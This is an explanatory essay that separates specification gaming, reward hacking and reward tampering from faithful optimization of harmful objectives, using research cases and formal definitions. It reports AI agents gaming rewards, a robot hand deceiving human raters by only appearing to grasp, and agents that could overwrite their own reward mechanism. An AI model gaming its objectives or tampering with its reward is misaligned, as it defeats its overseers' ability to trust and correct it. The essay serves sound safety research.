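# Telling specification gaming apart from faithful optimization of a harmful objective

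## Objectives, rewards and intentions

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system uses a loophole to satisfy the objective people gave it without achieving the outcome they intended, much as a student can complete an assignment by copying a classmate's homework. A system can also do harm without any loophole, by faithfully pursuing a badly chosen objective. Several systems can also do harm together when each acts sensibly by its own objective but they collectively use up a shared resource, such as a fishing ground. These three cases can look the same from outside, and people often call them all "reward hacking". The difference matters most when someone tries to fix the problem, because a better sensor may close a loophole but won't correct a badly chosen objective.

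Most of the vocabulary for telling these failures apart comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by trial and error.

### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. It then receives a new state and a number called the reward. The reward function sets the reward for each action in each state, and in the simplest case the designers write it by hand. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

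More precisely, training aims at the return, which is the reward from now on added up over time. The usual version discounts later rewards:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. When γ is 0, only the next reward matters, and when it is close to 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones. γ is as much a part of the objective as the reward function is, so two agents with identical rewards but different values of γ can treat a stock of fish very differently without either making a mistake.

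By convention, the reward calculation is part of the environment, because it defines the task and the agent should not be able to alter it at will. In the real world, it is only an assumption that the agent can't alter it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that every objective has some physical form, such as code on a computer or preferences in somebody's head, and that an agent acting in the world might be able to change it. Reward tampering means changing the mechanism that produces the reward instead of earning the reward.

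Language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, with their written responses as the actions. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three sources of reward. The first is human feedback. The second is automatic checking, mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. The third, for open-ended tasks, is a rubric, or list of explicit criteria. A second language model scores the response on these criteria, and the scores are combined into a single number. Once in use, a model also receives tasks in plain words, often with no reward attached.

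The specified objective is what people give the system, which may be a reward function, a score, a set of labels or a written instruction. It also includes the training environment, which Krakovna and colleagues count as part of the task specification. They mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The fault lay in the designers' assumptions about the simulator's physics. The intended outcome is what the people who set the task want to happen, whether or not they wrote it down.

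### Why designers use proxies

Most of what people want is hard to measure. The operators of a video site want viewers to be satisfied, but they can't measure satisfaction directly, so they count clicks and minutes watched. These counts are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the intended outcome.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, argue that the typical design of learning algorithms forces designers to write down a function that simplifies what they want. One of their examples is a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that was meant to give strong candidates high ratings. Amazon trained the tool on the résumés of people it had already hired, so the tool learned to favour candidates who resembled past hires, and it marked down résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain".

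Proxies often work well, though, as OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) acknowledges while describing one that failed. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress towards finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It outscored human players by about 20 percent on average without finishing the course.

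Sometimes a better measure exists but costs too much to use routinely. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on medical and science questions, using a cheap model to grade each answer against a rubric. A stronger grader would have cost 20 times as much, so they used it only for a check every 20 training steps. In the main medical run, both graders' scores rose at first. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then began to fall, while the cheap grader's score kept rising to 72 percent. By step 600, the stronger grader scored the model lower than it had at step 240.

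The stronger judge is also a model and can be wrong, so Yang and colleagues base their argument on the shapes of the two curves instead of treating its scores as the truth. A constant bias in that judge would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the other rises. Because errors that change along with the policy could have this effect, they also examined the criteria that the weaker judge wrongly marked as satisfied and how the answers changed. Both analyses suggested template-like shortcuts.

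Imperfect proxies may not always fail. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* claims in its subtitle that "LLM Post-training is Robust to Erroneous Rewards". This may well be compatible with the failure Yang and colleagues describe, because random errors give a policy little to learn from, and they attribute the failure to a rubric that stays fixed. If a criterion such as "well-organized" recurs across prompts and the judge marks it the same way each time, a tidy bulleted opening earns credit whatever the content. On this view, the size of a proxy's error matters less than whether training can find the error and repeat it.

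### Three objectives

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, sorts such failures using a scheme from earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. The ideal objective, or "wishes", is the hypothetical description of good behaviour that the designers have in mind. The design objective, or "blueprint", is the one they use to build the system. The revealed objective, or "behaviour", is the one that best describes what happens.

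Rudner and Toner illustrate nearly the same scheme with a robot that moves a mug. The designer's ideal is for the robot to put the mug in its new place within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything around it. The blueprint might be a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The formula has no term for whether the mug is full. The behaviour is what the robot does once somebody switches it on.

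In Shah and colleagues' account, a mismatch between the wishes and the blueprint leads to specification gaming, which researchers also call outer misalignment. A mismatch between the blueprint and the behaviour leads to goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment. In goal misgeneralization, the training feedback was correct but fitted more than one goal, and the system learned one that the designers did not intend. Shah and colleagues' running example is an agent that learned to follow an expert partner around a course and kept following when the partner led it the wrong way.

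A system has no unique revealed objective. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well in that setting. The system does not need to represent the goal internally or desire it. Several goals can therefore fit the same behaviour, and a change of setting can change which ones fit.

Not every departure from the design reveals a wrong goal. When the same researchers flipped their agent's view of the course upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They class this as a capability failure, because goal misgeneralization, as they define it, requires a system that stays competent but uses that competence for the wrong goal.

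The scheme only partly distinguishes gaming from faithful pursuit of a harmful objective. When the blueprint differs from the wishes, one agent might exploit a loophole in the blueprint, while another might follow the blueprint exactly and produce a result nobody wanted. The scheme attributes both failures to the same gap between wishes and blueprint. Harm can also occur without such a gap. Rudner and Toner note that a system with a well-specified objective can still do damage if its designer is malicious or does not care. The scheme also describes one system at a time, so it has no obvious place for harm caused by a group of agents whose separate objectives each look fine.

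### One lake, emptied five ways

The five invented stories below, which all end with an empty lake, help to keep the cases apart. The lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each month there is a harvest, and whatever is left then doubles, up to that limit. This growth rule comes from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which describes a simulated fishery built to test whether language models can share a resource.

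An owner tells an agent to keep a lake stocked, and checks the stock with a single sonar. The agent herds a few fish under the sonar and catches the rest, so the reading stays high though the lake is nearly empty. This is specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues describe a real example, in which a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and an object so that a human evaluator would think it was grasping the object.

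(b) The owner asks for the largest possible catch this month, and the agent takes every fish. This is faithful optimization of a harmful objective, because the largest possible catch plainly means emptying the lake.

(c) In a case of goal misgeneralization, designers train an agent on a correct reward, in lakes where buoys happen to mark the waters that can sustain fishing. The agent learns to fish wherever there are buoys, so in this lake, where buoys mark the spawning ground, it fishes there.

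(d) Five boats compete, and each earns reward only for its own catch. A boat that holds back leaves more fish for the other four, so no boat holds back. This is a collective-action failure, in which each agent acts well by its own objective but the group ends up worse off than if all had held back. The lake is a common-pool resource, which means that it is hard to keep users out and each user's harvest leaves less for the others.

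(e) A single agent pursues the right objective but overestimates how fast fish breed, so it harvests too many. This error of judgement is a failure of capability.

Someone who arrives at the shore afterwards finds no fish and can't tell from that which story led to this. Watching the agent would help less than one might expect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a policy π as the result of two hidden parts, a reward function R, which the agent pursues, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R).

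For any policy and any reward function whatever, they show, some planner connects the two. The proof takes a line: pick the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. A natural reply is that such a planner is absurd, and that a preference for simple explanations ought to rule it out. Their main result is that it doesn't. Absurd explanations are among the simplest available, for example that the agent has no preferences at all and just does what it does. And any sensible explanation has a twin of about the same complexity with both parts reversed, an agent that wants the exact opposite and is systematically wrong about how to get it. (This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since how simple an explanation is depends on the language one uses to write it down.)

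The same problem makes (b) hard to separate from (e) in the lake example. An agent that takes every fish may be skillfully maximizing this month's catch, or it may be trying to conserve the fish and doing it badly. Real cases can also combine these explanations. Piatti and colleagues reward each agent in their fishery for its own catch, as in (d), but they attribute the failures of most models to an inability to think through the long-term effects of their actions on the group, which sounds more like (e).

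Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer trying to infer what humans want needs assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. An artificial agent is an easier case in one respect, because many of the missing facts are on record. Somebody wrote the request in (b) and the rewards in (d). An investigator can look up where the buoys stood in the training lakes of (c), or move them and run the agent again. If the agent in (e) makes forecasts, the investigator can compare them with what the fish did. The owner's intention is harder to establish because it may never have been written down, and much of the difference between (a) and (b) depends on it.

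## What counts as specification gaming

Researchers encountered specification gaming well before they had a name for it. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best-scoring designs and varies them, to produce a circuit that would oscillate at a steady 25 kilohertz. They left out capacitors, the parts that normally set such a circuit's rhythm, to force an unusual solution. The winning circuit earned a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, the circuit had turned into a radio. The tracks on its board worked as an antenna, and it was amplifying signals from nearby computers. Some of these signals stayed stable for the two milliseconds that the researchers measured.

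### From "reward hacking" to "specification gaming"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) mentions this kind of circuit as an early case of "reward hacking". The paper defines reward hacking as maximizing the written objective through an easy trick that "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which may close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no messes, or make messes if it is rewarded for cleaning them up.

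"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" separates reward hacking from negative side effects, though both come from a wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. It still moves the box as intended, but the objective didn't account for the vase. This distinction is close to the difference between gaming an objective and faithfully pursuing a harmful one.

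"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines reward hacking broadly enough to blur the difference between specification gaming and faithful optimization of a harmful objective. Suppose a designer notices that a cleaning robot uses more supplies when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain. The paper counts this as reward hacking, but one could also say that the robot faithfully optimized its reward function.

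In 2018 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna merged several lists of examples into one, titled *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Her term covers any solution that literally satisfies the stated objective but fails to solve the problem the designer had in mind, whether it comes from reinforcement learning or an evolutionary algorithm. She calls the category "somewhat vague" and restricts it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", so a robot that walks badly does not qualify. This rule makes the list convincing but a poor guide to borderline cases. The list also cannot show how often gaming happens.

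By 2020 the list had grown to around 60 examples, and Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had defined specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Most later work cites this definition. It does not mention loopholes, although they use the word when they explain the idea. In their opening example, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold and finds that his food does too. This fits the definition, but it is hard to point to a loophole in his wish, since "everything" plainly includes food.

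Some researchers define specification gaming without requiring a loophole. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation function and the model's developers or users did not intend it. In one of its tests, the prompt states which wrong answer the grader will score highest, and a language model that chooses that answer counts as gaming. This definition suits experiments because nobody has to decide what a loophole is, but it also counts much faithful optimization as gaming. For example, if an owner asks for the largest possible catch and an agent empties the lake, the agent is gaming under this definition, provided the owner did not mean to lose the fish.

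To keep those cases apart, the definition needs three conditions:

1. The behaviour does well by the specified objective.
2. It misses the intended outcome.
3. It gets there through a loophole, which means that it fits the letter of the objective but not its plain meaning.

The third condition is hard to apply to reward functions because a formula, unlike a sentence, has no plain meaning separate from its literal one. To find a loophole in a formula, we have to consider what its designers thought each term measured.

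### Two ways to judge the same behaviour

Whether specification gaming is a failure depends on what one is trying to build. Krakovna and colleagues describe two viewpoints. Someone who develops learning algorithms wants agents that achieve whatever objective they are given. If this researcher uses Atari games to test whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks, it doesn't matter whether the agent wins through a loophole. If anything, a loophole is a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to score. Someone who wants a robot to do a job sees the same behaviour as a failure. Krakovna and colleagues blame this failure on the task specification rather than the algorithm, which achieved the objective it was given.

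A better algorithm can make the outcome worse, because it may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. Dharna and colleagues describe a case that seems to support this. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) set an agent the task of reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. Their agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, far more often than earlier ones, but it did so without leaving the first level. The agent hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which made the agent hallucinate, so the monsters around it kept changing appearance. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the reward function recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more deeply, helped by a reward signal they had derived from a language model.

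Skill at the real task can also make gaming less likely, though. An agent that OpenAI researchers trained to play Minecraft found that clicking on an item in the recipe book and then closing the inventory made the item appear. The reward function counted the item as obtained, but the agent couldn't use it. Another version of the agent, which had first learned from the opening minutes of human games, did not do this. The researchers guessed that this was because it already understood basic crafting well. An agent that can make real tools has a reason to ignore the glitch, since real tools lead to larger rewards later.

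Surprise alone is not a mark of gaming. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, placed a stone on the fifth line in a position where convention allowed only the third or fourth. This was the famous move 37, and it helped to win the game. It did well by the specified objective in a way nobody expected, but winning was also the intended outcome, so the second condition fails. (Krakovna and colleagues put move 37 and their gaming cases on a single spectrum, with no objective way to divide it.)

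### The Lego brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. So they added smaller rewards for the intermediate stages. In the published version, reaching the brick earned 0.125, lifting it earned 0.25 and stacking it earned 1. In an earlier design, they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent collected it by flipping the brick over.

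According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is upside down. All three conditions seem to hold, because the agent earned reward, it stacked nothing, and the designers had assumed that a raised bottom face meant a raised brick.

The first condition is looser than it sounds, because an agent can game an objective without coming near its maximum. Popov and colleagues report that the flip earned only the reward for an intermediate stage. If the amounts were the same as in the published version, a proper stack would have earned four times as much. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that not every known example is the highest-scoring behaviour under the proxy.

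Popov and colleagues mention two other failures that are a good test of Krakovna's rule about clear hacks. In one, the arm learned to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, which looks like merely a poor solution. The other is harder to classify. The agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. It found no trick and only responded to a gap between the two rewards, but it still satisfied the reward as written without completing the task. None of these failures lasted, and the final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

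### The boat

The CoastRunners boat meets the first condition much more fully. It circled a lagoon without finishing the race and outscored human players by about 20 percent. OpenAI reported that circling earned more than was possible by completing the course normally, even though the boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way. If the intended outcome was to finish the race, the boat also clearly missed it.

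People can reasonably disagree about whether the third condition is met. The game didn't malfunction, since the targets reappear by design and players score by hitting them. If somebody had asked for as many points as possible, circling the lagoon would have been an excellent and perfectly faithful answer. But OpenAI had put the game into a benchmark for racing, with the score as a stand-in for progress, and given that purpose, the lagoon is a loophole. This argument applies very broadly, though, because designers always use a proxy to stand for something else, so nearly every proxy that fails would contain a loophole.

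Krakovna and colleagues' explanation of the case leans towards the second reading. They call the points a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards some further goal. Shaping is safe when it is "potential-based", which means, leaving discounting aside, that the bonus for each step equals the change in some fixed measure of progress:

bonus = Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here Φ (phi) might be how far along the course the boat is. An agent that goes round in a circle ends where it began, so its bonuses add up to zero. Points for targets that keep reappearing don't cancel, and each lap of the lagoon adds more. This is a convincing explanation of why the boat circled. It is less convincing as evidence of a loophole, because the points were the game's own score and the agent's only reward, not something OpenAI had added to guide the boat towards a separately rewarded finish.

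### The robot hand

The simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera and only seemed to grasp an object was trained without a hand-written reward function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The system uses many such choices to build a model of what the person wants, then trains the agent to score well according to that model. In the grasping task, the clips showed the hand from only one angle.

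This is the clearest of the three cases. The raters approved although the hand held nothing, and no one who wanted a grasp would accept something that only looked like one from a single angle. None of the definitions requires an intention to deceive, although OpenAI does write of policies that "trick the evaluators". Training reinforced whatever produced the clips the raters preferred. Amodei and colleagues make much the same point about bugs in a reward function, which for the agent are "simply how the environment works".

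### Flawed rewards and loose environments

To repair one of these systems, a person needs to know where the weakness lies. Dharna and colleagues divide the cases into two groups. In one, the agent follows the rules of its environment, but a flawed reward function rewards the wrong behavior. During a 2021 NetHack competition, for example, many agents that were supposed to progress through the dungeon stayed near the top and killed monsters for points. Repairing such a system means changing what earns reward.

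In other cases, the reward is reasonable but the environment is under-constrained, and the agent finds a glitch or omission. Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground that at first had no edges. The hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it forever. Dharna and colleagues recommend fixing the bug in such cases or enforcing the constraint the designers left unstated.

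The second condition is somewhat harder to apply in under-constrained environments, because the agent often does achieve what the reward describes. The hiders did stay hidden. Later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, thanks to a quirk in how the simulator applied forces, and they did find the hiders. Baker and colleagues had wanted the kind of strategy a human player might try, so the behaviour misses the intended outcome only if that outcome includes the means as well as the result. It usually does, but people seldom write down which means they would object to.

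Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary between their two groups is "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and environments specify a task jointly. For example, agents learning to command armies in the strategy game StarCraft II discovered that if they ran outside the area where they had control, the game's built-in AI took over and fought quite well for them. Dharna and colleagues list this as a weakness of the environment because the researchers responded by changing the boundary logic. They write that they would have listed it under flawed rewards if the researchers had instead penalized the agents for leaving the area. They put the hide-and-seek case with the environments because Baker and colleagues had changed both the environment and the rewards, adding walls and a penalty for straying outside them.

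If a case's group depends on which repair is chosen, nobody can use the group to choose the repair. The sorting also doesn't follow the repairs consistently. Dharna and colleagues place the robot hand under flawed rewards, but OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. Dharna and colleagues place the radio circuit under environments, though Bird and Layzell pointed out that their scoring function rewarded amplifiers even when the output was noise. Either shielding the laboratory or measuring for longer might have stopped that exploit.

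The boat could also belong to either group. It is listed under flawed rewards, but Dharna and colleagues remark that it would probably not have circled if the course had had no lagoon or a different layout of targets. Of the three main cases, only the Lego brick fits clearly in one group, because its reward used the wrong reference point. The division is probably more useful as a reminder to check both the reward and the environment than as a diagnosis. An engineer who keeps adjusting the reward may never check what happens at the edge of the map.

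### Where reward tampering fits

Tampering raises a different problem because the agent changes the mechanism that produces its reward. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a form of reward hacking, often called "wireheading". Their example is a board-game program that interferes with the sensor that counts the score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) also uses "reward hacking" as the general term but distinguishes two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, while in reward tampering it interferes with the process that computes the reward.

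They separate gaming from tampering because the two need different remedies. In principle, a more accurate reward function cures gaming, but it does nothing against an agent that bypasses the reward function. Preventing tampering therefore requires stronger software, hardware and feedback channels. At the time, they found the existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived". One was a bug in Super Mario World that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which an agent could in theory use to overwrite its score with a higher one.

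*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) excludes gaming from its subject and describes two types of tampering. The first is tampering with the reward function. A user hopes that the reward function running on the computer will match the intended one, or come to match it, as long as certain conditions hold, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. The agent tampers with the reward function if its influence makes one of those conditions fail. The second type is input tampering, in which the agent inappropriately influences the information that the reward function receives about the world.

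Input tampering resembles the robot hand, which controlled what its raters could see, and the cleaning robot that closes its eyes. One could reply that the hand left the camera alone and only moved in front of it, as a hand has to. Whether the hand tampered with its input then depends largely on what "inappropriately" means. Krakovna and colleagues give an example where it is hard to judge whether a system's influence is inappropriate. A traffic system can satisfy its users by giving them good directions, or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, which changes the preferences that were supposed to guide it.

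Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise". A reward function assigns a number to each state of the environment. If the description of the state includes the effects of tampering, such as an altered sensor or memory register, the designers could in principle have written a reward function that penalizes every such state. An agent that tampers and still gets a high reward has therefore gamed the reward function by exploiting an omission in it.

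This is mathematically right, but it assumes the reward function is still there to apply the penalty. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent could take actions that physically replace this function. After that, a penalty in the old function has no effect. They suggest penalizing the agent while it is planning the replacement, which would require a system that can predict where its plans lead.

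## Formal definitions of reward hacking and what they leave out

Mathematical definitions of reward hacking compare the proxy reward function used in training with a "true" reward function, a hypothetical one that scores behaviour exactly as the designers would. This avoids having to decide whether an agent has used a loophole, which is often hard.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues proposed the first formal definition in 2022. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected return of a policy π under two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

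J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable. The definition is relative to an environment and a set of policies, and the choice of set matters a great deal.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], with one number per room in that order. The owner might ask only for the attic and the bedroom, which gives the proxy [1, 1, 0], or only for the attic, which gives [1, 0, 0]. The table shows the total reward for each of the eight combinations.

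| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe because whenever one set of cleaned rooms scores higher than another under it, the higher-scoring set's true reward is at least as high. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable. A robot that switched from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic would raise its proxy score from 0 to 1 while its true reward fell from 2 to 1.

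In this example, a proxy can safely leave rooms out as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room it includes. It can also safely ignore some differences in value. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable. If the kitchen's value rises from 2 to 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen, worth 3.

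### Why so few proxies pass

Even the proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe only because the robot follows fixed plans. If it could also choose at random, it might always clean the kitchen and toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. The expected reward of this plan is 1.5 under the true reward and 0.5 under the proxy. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both, so the proxy now favours the worse plan, and the pair is hackable.

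Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They call a reward function trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same expected return, and they call two reward functions equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the current state, possibly at random. They prove that if two reward functions are unhackable and non-trivial on the set of all stationary policies, then they are equivalent on that set. The theorem holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions where every state is reachable, and it makes no other assumption about how actions change the state.

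The paper's abstract mentions only the case in which one reward is constant, but equivalent rewards, which rank policies the same way, are also unhackable. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives the wrong values but ranks every output correctly. Potential-based shaping also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because its bonuses for progress cancel out when the agent returns to the state where it started.

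The proof depends on a simple fact about expected return. For each state s and action a, the visit count F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Expected return is the sum of the rewards, weighted by these counts:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F^π(s, a)

We can therefore treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as a tilted plane over the space of those points. If one plane rises to the north and another to the north-east, someone walking west-north-west goes up the first and down the second. Such a direction exists unless both planes rise in exactly the same direction. Stochastic policies leave room to move in any direction, because a slight change in the action probabilities slightly changes the visit counts. Since the planes don't curve, two rewards that rise and fall together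 over every small step also do so over every large one.

Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Each set still contains policies that can be varied slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

If the list of policies is finite, a proxy can overlook a difference between two policies without inverting any. There are gaps between the policies' visit counts, so one can gradually rotate the reward's slope towards its reverse and stop when two policies first tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem for finite sets left out: the visit counts must not all lie on a single line. Along a line, a slope can only go up, go down or stay level, so tying two different points ties all of them.

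A pair of rewards can be hackable without any hacking taking place. In the cleaning example, a robot that cleans all three rooms also earns the top score under [1, 0, 0]. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the definition as covering cases where optimizing the proxy lowers true performance. The definition that Skalse and colleagues wrote is broader, requiring only that the two rewards disagree about some pair of policies, even if training would never find either one. They concede that it is arguably too strict, since a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a way to solve climate change, even though its reward would undervalue that behaviour.

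### Proxies that were good to begin with

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually have a familiar range of behaviour in mind and pick a proxy that tracks the goal within that range. Their definition of reward hacking therefore refers to a base policy, which produces the familiar behaviour, and it has two conditions.

The first is that the proxy reward R̃ and the true reward R have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

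r = E[ (R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ(R̃) × (R − mean of R)/σ(R) ] > 0

Here E is the average over those states and actions, and σ is the standard deviation. The second condition is that a policy optimized for the proxy ends up with a lower true return than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Without a threshold like this, any mediocre result would count as hacking. The base policy is a natural choice because if the optimized agent does worse, the designer might have been better off keeping the base policy.

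Laidlaw and colleagues tried the definition in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with simulated human drivers. The true reward was negative total commute time, and the proxy was average speed. Under a base policy modelled on human driving, higher speeds correlated with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the cars on speed alone, the cars learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The median true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

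They found the same pattern in four other settings, including a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered to it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds directly on their definition.

### A broken proxy and a reversed reward

To see how the definitions differ, suppose someone on the traffic project flips a sign by mistake, so the cars earn reward for long commutes. The reward is then −R, where R is the reward the designers intended.

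Under the 2022 definition, a proxy is hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of even one pair of policies. Average speed is hackable because it ranks ramp-blocking above ordinary driving, and the true reward ranks them the other way. The reversed reward, −R, is also hackable, since it reverses the ranking of every pair of policies with different commute times. The definition therefore puts both cases in one class, even though average speed gets only some of those pairs wrong.

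The correlation-based definition counts the ramp-blocking cars as reward hacking, because speed meets both conditions, but it excludes the reversed reward. Training on the reversed reward would presumably make commutes far worse than under the base policy. However, the reversed reward fails the correlation condition, since its correlation with the true reward is −1 under any base policy for which the true reward varies. Laidlaw and colleagues intended this result because, they argue, a reversed reward was never a good proxy.

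*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the 2022 definition to a set of two policies, the optimized one and a reference policy. On this set, hackability means that the two rewards disagree about whether training improved on the reference, which is close to Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold. A reversed reward would still count as hackable, because only the correlation condition rules it out and the 2022 definition does not include that condition.

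The sign of the correlation matters because it determines whether optimization initially raises or lowers the average true reward. Suppose a language model gives one response to each prompt, and optimization multiplies the probability of each response by e^(λR̃), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the two rewards under the original model, which has the same sign as their correlation.

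*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for methods that generate several responses and keep one that scores well. It uses "reward hacking" when true reward rises and later falls as selection gets stronger, and lists "immediate decline" as a separate case.

The difference also affects whether a designer can still use the reward to improve the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues retrained their cars with a penalty for states and actions that are rare under the base policy. The best version raised the true reward to −1,150, about twice as good as the base policy. With a reversed reward, a penalty of this kind could at best keep the cars driving as they did under the base policy, because every gain in −R is a loss in R.

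Neither definition measures how bad the outcome is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose measuring this against two reference points. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys an agent, and the orthogonal value is the value of events unrelated to what people want. An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. If a robot knocks over a vase, the outcome is worse than the baseline, but not by nearly enough to be a catastrophe.

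They avoid using the worst possible outcome as a reference point because that is what a capable, malicious agent would achieve. They compare people who clear a rainforest, and harm its animals as a by-product, with people who set out to torture the animals. By this comparison, a capable agent optimizing a reversed reward could do much more harm than one optimizing a carelessly specified reward.

### Sudden drops in true reward

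Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition partly because a proxy can look safe for a long time and then fail suddenly. Some of their evidence came from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which used nine flawed proxies across four simulated tasks: traffic control, a pandemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues trained agents with neural networks of different sizes and measured both proxy reward and true reward. True reward fell with five of the nine proxies. With four of those five, it fell abruptly at some level of capability, a change Pan and colleagues called a phase transition.

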